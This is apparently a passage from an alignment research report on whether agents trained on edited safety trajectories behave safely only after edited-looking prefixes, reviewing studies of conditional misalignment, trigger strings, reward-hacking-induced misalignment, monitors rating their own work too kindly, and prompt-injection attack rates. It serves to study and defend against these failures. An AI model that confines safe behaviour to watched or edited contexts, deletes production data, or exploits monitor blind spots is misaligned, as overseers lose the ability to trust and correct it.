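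*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action as the misleading cue, and a language-model agent can always see its previous actions. In a fully rewritten run, the careful decision at step 3 follows careful decisions at steps 1 and 2. The agent could learn to decide whether to be careful based on whether it has been careful so far, and then one careless step would lead to more. Rewording the messages would not remove this cue, because it lies in the actions.

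Causal confusion is still an active research problem. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked to direct the learner's attention to what matters. Edited trajectories have no such record, but an editor could note which fact in the prefix made the original action unsafe.

The brake light went on and off during the demonstrations, so relying on it lowered the loss. But relying on signs of editing lowers the loss only when the training set also contains unedited runs with different behaviour.

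When two policies have equal loss, the model could still learn whichever is easier. An editor's style appears in nearly every sentence, whereas the real reason for caution may be one line of tool output showing that production uses the volume. Style is therefore an easy cue to learn, but π_narrow also has to preserve the old behaviour in contexts that don't look edited, and nothing in an all-edited training set requires that. This makes it hard to tell from theory alone which policy is easier for a large model to learn.

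### Past actions as evidence of who is acting

A model could also end up acting safely only in some contexts if it treats its earlier text as evidence of whose behaviour it should continue. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the underlying mistake with an example in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices that leave out the prize's location.

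The model predicts the expert well. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. When the model has to choose a box itself, it can only guess, but it then draws the same inference from its own guess and predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action a as an intervention, written do(a), which provides no evidence about where the prize already was. With θ for the prize's location:

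P(θ = a | a) = 1, but P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2

In a trajectory, the hidden variable could be the author. Take the mixed training set described above, in which the editor is always safe and the original agent is safe 5% of the time. As in the earlier example, the agent introduces a step with a curt phrase nine times in ten and the editor one time in ten. A model trained on both begins a run with even odds on the author. If it happens to write a curt phrase at step 1, the probability that it is continuing an editor's run falls to 10%, and its probability of acting safely at step 3 becomes

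0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%

If the model writes a full sentence instead, the probability is 90.5%. A second curt phrase at step 2 would lower the 14.5% to about 6%. The model chose these phrases at random, and they are unrelated to whether production uses the volume.

Treating the phrases as interventions would remove their influence, but the agent would still act safely only 52.5% of the time because careless demonstrations would still make up half of what it learned. Ortega and colleagues also point out that the delusion matters less when observations reveal the hidden variable. An instruction to check before deleting, present in both training and deployment, might reveal that variable to an agent.

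They also show that supervised learning can teach a system to treat its actions as interventions if the training uses counterfactual error signals. Replacing one unsafe step in the agent's own run is similar, because the editor shows what a careful agent would have done at a point the real agent reached by itself.

Even without training on edited runs, models judge risk differently when the text is their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models often rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appears in their own turn than when a user presents it. The effect was strongest when the model had generated the action itself. Simply stating who wrote the action typically moved average ratings by less than half a point out of ten.

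In one study, GPT-5's ratings of its own bug fixes distinguished working fixes from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated them in a fresh context. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated a fix in the same reply that contained it, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's fixes stayed at 0.99 when the fixes appeared in Claude's own turns. A developer who tested a monitor only on other models' work would therefore overestimate how well it judges its own. Tests that use edited prefixes could make an agent look safer than it is in the same way, although this study measured ratings in short exchanges, not choices in long runs.

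### Inoculation by accident

Developers can also confine a behaviour to certain contexts on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model with a system prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, then remove the prompt at test time. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. Only the Spanish examples included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish". Without that prompt, the trained model answered new questions in French and never in Spanish.

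Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. A full rewrite might have the same effect by accident. If two careful steps by the editor raise the untrained agent's probability of the read-only query from 5% to 60%, the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.5, leaving less for training to correct. A developer can check for this before training by comparing how often the agent acts safely after each kind of prefix.

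The meaning of the prompt matters too. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by training with a prompt that described the coding fault and then removing the prompt. When they instead put a meaningless string of symbols in front of every training example, the model still misbehaved without the string.

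But when 6,000 insecure examples carried the string and 6,000 secure ones didn't, the model misbehaved only if the string was present. The meaningless string became a trigger when it appeared only in the insecure examples, but not when it appeared in every example. This fits the argument about the loss, and suggests that a stray double space in every edited run would not confine safe behaviour to contexts that contain it. Careful prose is a more worrying cue because, like a prompt, it makes careful behaviour more likely.

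Researchers can also tie beliefs to a context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tunes models on documents that assume a false fact is true, with the fact in a tagged block at the start. This produced a stronger belief than prompting alone, but the models abandoned it more easily when challenged than models trained without the tag did. The models without the tag were trained on 10,000 documents per fact and the others on only 200 to 500, so the belief may have been weaker because of the smaller training set rather than the tag.

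### Behaviour confined to contexts that resemble training

The closest evidence comes from chat models that learned to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%. This format resembles the training examples that contained insecure code, though there is nothing harmful in the request itself.

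The cue can be hard to predict. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's persona, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona rarely appeared without a system prompt, but it returned in some models when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If shared words can bring back a behaviour even when the new prompt means the opposite, an editor's recurring phrases might also bring one back.

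One of their experiments varied how off-policy the training data were. Five models wrote confident wrong answers to trivia questions. For each question, the researchers ranked the answers by how surprising each was to the model being trained, then built five training sets, one for each rank. Every example included a system prompt asking for wrong answers to trivia. They then gave the trained models unrelated questions with the same system prompt.

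DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the first, least surprising set. This rose to 8.7% for the fourth set, then fell to 7.4% for the fifth. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.7% for the first set to 15.8% for the fourth. At one point the paper describes these figures as the share of "obviously wrong" answers, which would measure the trained habit rather than misalignment. The rates showed no such rise when the training data lacked the system prompt, so more surprising data did not always have a stronger effect.

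This is the best available sign that off-policy data can strengthen context-dependent behaviour, but the cue was an explicit prompt, not the style of the text. The effect also varies between models and tasks. GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code requested for teaching purposes. When it later received a similar classroom request, it gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time if Claude had written the training code and 0% if GPT-4.1 had written it. On the trivia task, with a simple choice between two authors, Qwen's rates were 15.1% after training on its own answers and 16.1% after training on DeepSeek's.

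These experiments confine bad behaviour to certain contexts. A reinforcement-learning experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as Dubiński and colleagues describe it, comes closer to confining good behaviour. The models had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests. The result shows that safe behaviour can depend on context, but not that signs of editing are enough to trigger it, because chats and agent tasks differ far more than an agent's prose differs from an editor's.

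Later reinforcement learning may or may not help. The agent generates its own text during this training, so it can reach the unedited contexts where the narrow policy is unsafe. If the reward penalises unsafe deletions there, the narrow policy should change. If the reward counts only completed tasks, it may reinforce a deletion that gets the script running again. Training on chats alone might never produce the contexts where such deletions come up.

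Further fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a context-dependent behaviour. After Dubiński and colleagues trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python format, though this was still about ten times the rate without that format.

### Evidence that behaviour spreads

Fine-tuned behaviour can also spread too widely. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) finds that training on good advice in one domain can cause misaligned behaviour in another. Its example is advice to keep data, which helps researchers make their work reproducible but may violate users' privacy if a mobile app follows it. For a database agent, the equivalent would be asking permission to delete its own temporary files.

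In a 2026 experiment, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that honesty training generalized further with off-policy data. They trained two versions of GPT-4.1 to admit that an earlier answer was wrong, the first on mistakes it had made and the second on wrong answers it never gave. Each version then acted as a tutor with a hidden objective, such as obtaining the user's email address. The second version admitted its objective much more reliably.

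This is evidence against the simple idea that off-policy training produces behaviour that works only on off-policy text. But in the same experiment, both versions of the model rejected wrong answers to new questions less often when the answers were their own. Both rejected 89% of the wrong answers they would never give, but the version trained on foreign mistakes rejected only 27% of its own, compared with 47% for the other version. Some of the gap between own and foreign answers is to be expected, because a model is more likely to believe its own mistakes. The version trained on foreign mistakes also got 48% of a set of factual questions wrong, against 11% for the other. The results come from one model and largely from one random seed.

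A more speculative worry is that capable models will recognise artificial training data and discount it. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that models may come to distrust developers who train them on invented stories about well-behaved AI. One reply cited *Believe It or Not* (2025), which tested what makes synthetic documents effective at implanting false facts. Realism and apparent credibility mattered much less than whether the documents stated the fact directly and agreed with one another. The researchers began with poor documents that included unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Obvious signs of fabrication therefore don't necessarily prevent learning, at least for facts. The study doesn't show whether an agent would apply a rule in unedited contexts.

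### A test that crosses prefixes and decisions

None of these studies trained an agent on edited safety trajectories and then compared its behaviour after edited and unedited prefixes. A direct test would vary the prefix and the danger separately, much as *Self-Attribution Bias* separates where an action appears from who generated it:

1. Train the agent on edited runs. On new tasks, collect prefixes that the trained agent wrote itself and that lead to a risky decision, such as whether to delete a volume that production may use.
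2. Have the editor reword each prefix without changing its actions. These are the control edits.
3. Have the editor rewrite each prefix as it did for the training data, including more careful earlier actions, but stop at the same decision with the same relevant facts available.
4. Make a harmless version of each prefix by changing the tool output, so that the volume contains only temporary files that the agent created.
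5. Sample continuations from every prefix and record how often the agent checks or asks before it deletes anything.

The table gives invented results for five policies, as the percentage of continuations in which the agent checks or asks.

| Policy | Own prefix, risky | Reworded prefix, risky | Edited prefix, risky | Own prefix, harmless | Edited prefix, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every context | 95 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
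| Safe only after the editor's wording | 20 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe only after careful actions | 20 | 20 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Cautious about everything that looks edited | 20 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| Cautious about everything | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the test used only edited prefixes before risky decisions, all five policies would score 95%. Harmless decisions are needed to tell good judgement from general caution. The reworded prefixes help distinguish a response to the editor's wording from a response to earlier careful actions. However, an agent might become careful simply because it notices that someone has altered its earlier turns, and the reworded prefixes don't distinguish that from a response to the wording.

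The untrained agent has to be tested on the same prefixes. Suppose it acts safely after 5% of its own prefixes and 60% of edited ones, and training raises these rates to 20% and 95%. Of the final 75-point gap, 55 points existed before training. The gain after the agent's own prefixes is 15 points, or 43% of the 35-point gain after edited ones. Another paper on the same technique, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), estimates a similar ratio for traits such as playfulness and brevity, comparing how much training changes the trait in a neutral context with how much it changes the trait in the training context.

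With 200 independent prefixes of each kind and one continuation from each, safe-action rates of 95% and 75% would differ by about six standard errors. Rates of 95% and 90% would differ by only about two, so a developer who wants to detect small gaps needs more prefixes, not just more continuations from the same ones.

Finally, the agent has to run freely in a sandbox from the start of each task. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) notes that causally confused agents can predict recorded actions well and still perform poorly when their own actions determine what they see next. An agent that looks safe at fixed decision points might reach dangerous situations more often, or become less careful after its first mistake.

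A free run can also show whether wording causes the difference. De Haan and colleagues propose changing a suspected cue directly, for example by turning the brake light on or off and watching whether the expert still brakes. In a random half of a language-model agent's runs, the software could reword the agent's latest message in the editor's style before the next step, leaving the tool calls and their outputs unchanged. If the agent then deletes fewer production volumes in those runs than in the others, its safety depends on the wording.

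## Does making edits harder to detect produce safer agents?

Developers can bring corrections closer to what an agent would write itself in several ways, and agents trained on such corrections often do better. But none of the experiments that tried these methods measured both how detectable the corrections were and how safely the agent behaved afterwards, so any link between the two is an inference. The safety evidence comes from two studies that compare corrections written by the agent's own model with corrections written by others. Changing the author can affect the choice of safe action, the quality of the explanation and the length, as well as detectability.

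### Guidance that the agent never sees

The same model can write a better step if it has information that the agent lacks. In the database run, a developer could give it the hint that the volume also holds production data, let it write a new step 3, and delete the hint before training.

Dai and colleagues do this by stating the harmful goal openly only while the model writes the safe action. Supervision from 55 file-system tasks cut the share of successful attacks on Qwen3.5-9B from 59.0% to 6.1% in eight other tool domains, and the agent refused none of 50 harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain injected instructions, attack success fell less, from 20.7% to 13.1%, while success on harmless tasks rose from 83.5% to 88.7%.

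They also kept the agent fixed and changed which model wrote the safe actions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on 30 harmful tasks, and how often the agent stopped safely when it continued from a fixed point just after the final harmful request.

| Author of the safe actions | Successful attacks | Safe stops, training tasks | Safe stops, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the agent's own model | 0% | 94% | 95% |
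| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.3% | 84% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.3% | 84% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.7% | 66% | 56% |

The attack figures correspond to 0, 1, 4 and 11 successes, so only Kimi's result clearly differs from the agent's own. The safe-stop rates are based on more cases and follow much the same order. Dai and colleagues conclude that the agent reproduces its own kind of text more easily, which is plausible, but two features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. The agent's weights were frozen, and the encoder that steered it was a copy of the same model with only a small set of trainable weights, so unfamiliar text may have been harder to reproduce than in ordinary fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues also chose their training settings using the agent's own text and the same evaluation setup. One setting gives extra weight to the first 16 tokens of each correction, and reducing that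 to eight raised attack success from 0% to 43.3%, a larger difference than changing who wrote the corrections ever made. Settings chosen for Kimi's text might have narrowed the gap.

Yin and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on repairs of its own failed runs. They tested the model on AgentDojo and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents.

| Training | Injected instructions followed | User's task completed under attack | Harmful requests obeyed |
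|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Own repairs, filtered, no reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| A stronger model's repairs | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Own repairs, filtered, then reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

The full method beats the stronger model's repairs by 2.8 percentage points on injected instructions. Without reinforcement learning, the agent's own repairs do no better than the stronger model's. The paper doesn't make clear whether the agent trained on the stronger model's repairs also went through reinforcement learning. If it didn't, the whole advantage could come from that stage. (The abstract claims a 33.5% cut in attack success over strong baselines, but that figure matches the cut from the untrained model.)

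Yin and colleagues also leave the guidance in place. The model always sees the failed run and the checker's feedback during training, but sees neither in the test. It still became much safer, so at least some of the caution it learned in a clearly marked context carried over to an ordinary one. The researchers did not measure how safely the model acts when the marks are present, so it is unknown how much caution, if any, is lost without them.

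### What the guidance leaves behind

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, apply private guidance to whole runs. Their agents do computing tasks in a terminal, and the study measures only task success:

1. Qwen-3.8-27B attempts about 3,000 tasks under three kinds of control software, which differ in how they track progress and respond to failure.
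2. The same model turns each successful run it wants to rewrite into a runbook, a list of milestones, checks and common mistakes.
3. A second copy rejects runbooks that give away the solution.
4. A third copy follows the runbook to solve the task again in a fresh sandbox, under the ordinary control software.
5. The researchers keep the runs that pass, delete the runbook and fine-tune the model on them.

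On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the untrained model solved 57.0% at least once in three attempts. Fine-tuning on the original successful runs lowered this to 53.4%, while fine-tuning mainly on the rewritten runs raised it to 74.2%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, the figures were 1.5% for the untrained model, 4.5% after training on the originals and 9.1% after training mainly on the rewrites. The same model wrote both training sets, so a difference in authorship can't explain the gap. But the mainly rewritten set was far larger. It had 11,094 rewrites and 766 originals, while the other had 2,001 originals, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rewriting from that of volume.

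The runbook also leaves traces after it is deleted. In one task, the original run took 64 turns, many of them spent finding a working parser. The median successful rewrite took 32 turns, because the runbook already included one. Pairs of rewrites that followed the same runbook shared 19.1% of their commands on average, compared with 12.1% for pairs that followed different runbooks. In a second task, the gap was smaller (12.6% compared with 10.4%).

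Li and colleagues discard runs containing values that the agent could not have derived from the task or the environment. This filter removes the most obvious hindsight, but not runs in which the search is suspiciously short. For safety data, the missing search steps could be the important part, because a database agent trained only on runs where the right check comes immediately gets little practice at discovering that a check is needed.

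Zhang and colleagues offer a way to limit the guidance to the places where it matters. Their method, hinted decoding, runs two copies of the model at once. One sees the question and the correct answer, the other only the question, and the method combines their probabilities for each token:

log q = (1 − λ) log p_hinted + λ log p_plain + constant

Here λ grows from 0 to 1 with the entropy of the hinted copy. The hinted copy determines the text when its entropy is low, as it might be for a number in a proof, and the plain copy does when that entropy is high, usually because several phrasings would work. In the database run, the hinted copy would ideally determine that the query is read-only, and the plain copy would determine how the query is introduced.

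### The cost of another model's style

Zhang and colleagues tested hinted decoding on mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either on DeepSeek-R1's answers to a set of problems or on Qwen's own answers, with the wrong ones rewritten. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Training data | Competition maths | General maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 52.3 | 61.8 |
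| DeepSeek-R1's answers | 30.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 |
| Own answers, failures rewritten by prompting | 35.1 | 52.4 | 60.3 |
| Own answers, failures rewritten by hinted decoding | 36.6 | 53.4 | 60.3 |

Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers made this model worse at the subject they covered, even though the answers were correct and came from a stronger model. The same data improved the base version, which had not yet been through chat training, on all three measures. One explanation is that the answers impose an unfamiliar way of reasoning on a model that already has its own. The model may then retain its knowledge but apply it less well, and a little further training in its old style might recover most of the loss. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

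A drop in capability can also make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that fails early never reaches the dangerous step. Dai and colleagues therefore count deliberate safe stops separately from attacks that failed for other reasons. With no defence, the Ministral agent completed 48.2% of their attacks and stopped safely in 34.0%. In the remaining 18% it did neither, for example because it ran out of time or issued an invalid command. A study that reported only harmful outcomes would count those runs as safe.

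Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring detectability and later performance together. They score the rewritten answers with the centred log-likelihood, which compares each token's probability with the model's uncertainty at that point. Answers produced by hinted decoding fit the model better than those produced by prompting, and models trained on the hinted-decoding answers do better at maths. But better rewrites could also explain most of the gain, and the experiments don't involve agents or safety.

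### The agent starts and an expert finishes

An alternative is to leave the corrections in another model's style and change where they begin. An agent that learns only from an expert's complete runs gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the expert seldom makes them. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured this problem on software bug-fixing tasks. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and compared the student's histories with the expert's. After about turn 10 they diverged sharply, even though the student had already trained on the expert's runs.

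Their remedy has four steps:

1. The student starts the task.
2. At a turn chosen at random between 0 and 30, the software hands the whole history to the expert, without telling it that another model wrote the earlier steps.
3. The expert finishes the task. The researchers discard the run if the result fails the project's tests, or if the run contains long repetitive loops.
4. They train the student only on the expert's part.

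A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 handover runs and 961 complete runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 23 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified than one trained on 2,000 complete expert runs. When the mixture included more expert runs, the student solved 40.0% of the tasks, up from 31.2% before this training. Lauffer and colleagues did not measure safety.

This method doesn't disguise the expert's text, so a classifier could probably detect the change of author at the handover easily. The benefit more likely comes from the prefix, because the student trains on good decisions at points it reaches by itself. The prefix also makes the cue-based policy described earlier harder to learn, at least for the first decision after the handover, because the student generated everything before that decision.

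Being on-policy did not by itself make the student's text useful for training. When the researchers also trained on the student's part of each run, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to its starting level. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on its own complete runs made it considerably worse, even though every run had passed the tests. A smaller student gained or lost little from its own text in either experiment. A correction has to be better than what the agent already does, and training an agent on its own runs without any guidance or repair may only reinforce its bad habits.

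### When the agent's own history misleads the expert

The closer the history is to the agent's own, the more of the agent's mistakes the expert inherits. When Claude took over from the student on 2,308 tasks, 62.3% of the finished runs passed, compared with 36% for the student alone. Claude had solved each of these tasks at least once when working from the start, so taking over midway probably caused some of the failures. The comparison is loose because the researchers chose tasks that Claude had already solved, and it might have failed some of them on a second attempt anyway.

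Lauffer and colleagues also trained on handovers from different parts of the run, with 372 handover runs and 372 expert runs in each training set. Training on early, middle and late handovers led to scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. They conclude that later switching helps more, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight tasks out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

The risk is greater for safety corrections because no test suite catches a slightly careless ending. Some models also go along with misconduct in their history, as Claude 3 Haiku often did in Wang and colleagues' tests. An expert that takes over after the database agent has found someone else's token might treat the token as authorised and use it. Checking the expert's steps therefore matters more after a long student history than after a short one.

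Handing over at a random point also wastes many runs, because the switch may come long before the risky decision or after the deletion. Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* mentions the alternative of switching when the student gets off track. For safety data, a monitor could trigger the switch just before a destructive command, if it recognises the command in time.

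### Training on some tokens and not others

A correction contains many tokens that have nothing to do with safety, and training on all of them also teaches the agent the editor's style. Dai and colleagues compare each correction with what the agent produces by itself from the same prefix. If the agent already stops safely, they train on nothing. If it decides to stop but gets the command wrong, they train only on the stop command. Otherwise they train on the whole correction. They don't report a version that always trains on the whole correction, so we don't know how much this selection contributes.

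They do test the weights, which make the opening of the reasoning and the tokens that determine the action count four times as much as the rest of the selected text. On the 30 harmful tasks, attack success was 0% with both weights, 33.3% without the extra weight on the opening, and 20.0% without the extra weight on the action. The words before a safe action evidently help to produce it, so a developer who trained only on the tool call, to avoid copying the editor's prose, might lose much of the benefit.

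Zhang and colleagues select in nearly the opposite direction. Their training method gives less weight to tokens that fit the model poorly, in order to protect what it already knows. It multiplies each token's loss by p^γ, where p is the token's probability, γ = exp(−φ), and φ is the centred log-likelihood. In the database run, the token that chooses the read-only query has a probability of 5% and a φ of about −2.8. Then γ is about 16, and

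0.05¹⁶ ≈ 10⁻²¹

so the agent would learn essentially nothing from the one token that makes the run safe. A familiar token with a probability of 90%, where the only alternative has 10%, keeps 92% of its loss. Zhang and colleagues designed the weighting for data in which improbable tokens are often errors. In safety data the improbable token may be the whole lesson, and the formula can't tell the two apart.

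A cruder version of their method, which trained only on tokens whose φ was above a cutoff, shows that selecting too strictly for fit can hurt performance even in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.7% on six benchmarks with a cutoff of −1, 59.1% with −5 and 52.5% with −10. The strictest cutoff removed useful but difficult tokens, and the loosest let in too much noise. A cutoff of −5 would keep the read-only query but −1 would remove it, and both would remove an action that the agent takes once in a thousand attempts.

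### Choosing the likeliest correction

Instead of changing how a correction is written, a developer can collect several and keep the one the agent's model assigns the highest probability. In the database run, the most likely next action is the deletion, so the developer has to remove unsafe candidates before comparing probabilities. The comparison should use the average per token, because a total favours short texts. The model has to score each candidate after the prefix the agent will see in deployment, without any hint used to produce the candidate.

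Even among safe candidates, the most likely one may be a poor example to learn from. Chat models often produce flat refusals, so a refusal could easily score higher than a query that solves the user's problem. Yin and colleagues found that choosing repairs by one criterion, in their case security, made the agent less useful. It followed 55.2% of injected instructions, close to the 54.0% under their full method, but completed only 28.6% of the users' tasks, compared with 39.2% under the full method. The full method first drops repairs that refuse needlessly or abandon the task. It then removes any repair that another one matches or beats on every criterion, and favours balanced repairs among the rest.

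Their formula for the final choice also includes the model's own probability for each repair, but that probability is conditioned on the repair prompt, which includes the failed run. A repair that is likely given that prompt can still be rare in an ordinary run. They didn't compare the most likely acceptable repair with a random acceptable one, so their results don't show whether choosing likelier repairs helps.

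One of their experiments suggests that other qualities of an edit matter more than how hard it is to detect. The trained agent became safer when there were more candidate repairs per failure, even though the stricter selection this allows should make the accepted repairs less typical of the model's output. The agent followed 63.8% of injected instructions with one candidate, 54.0% with eight and 53.2% with 16, while task completion rose from 27.1% to 39.2% and then 40.1%.

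### Selecting edits until a classifier fails

A developer might also filter edits with a classifier, generating many versions of each edit and keeping those that the classifier misclassifies as the agent's own. The classifier's accuracy will then fall towards 50%, but only because the selection removed the cues that this classifier relies on.

Suppose an editor's runs differ from the agent's safe runs in two unrelated ways. The editor introduces the query with a full sentence 90% of the time, and the agent does so 10% of the time. The editor also checks the volume's size before its users in 80% of runs, and the agent does so in 30%. A classifier that has learned only the first difference is right 90% of the time. The developer then keeps enough edits with curt introductions to match the agent's rate exactly, and the classifier's accuracy drops to chance. A new classifier that looks at the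 order of the checks is still right 75% of the time, so the total variation is at least 0.5. An agent could therefore act safely 50 percentage points more often after edited prefixes than after its own, even though the developer's classifier does no better than chance.

Real text can contain many such cues, which is why removing punctuation and formatting from chat replies barely lowered the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier.

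Selection can also introduce new cues. If the editor's curt versions tend to omit the reason for the check, a set of curt versions will contain fewer reasons than the agent's own safe runs. A classifier can learn to detect the missing reasons, and the agent loses the text that explains when to be careful.

The filter is most harmful if the classifier was trained to distinguish edited runs from their unsafe originals. The safe action is then the clearest sign of an edit, so the edits that pass the filter will be those that correct the least. Using the agent's own safe runs from the same prefixes as the unedited examples avoids rewarding unsafe edits, but the filter may still reject safe actions that the agent rarely chooses.

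To find out whether selection has removed more than the cues one classifier used, the developer has to train new classifiers, preferably of a different kind, on the selected edits and test them on runs not used in the selection. If the new classifiers also fail to detect the edits, the remaining differences are probably small or hard to learn. The agent may still respond to those differences, and the developer can find out only by comparing its behaviour after edited and unedited prefixes.
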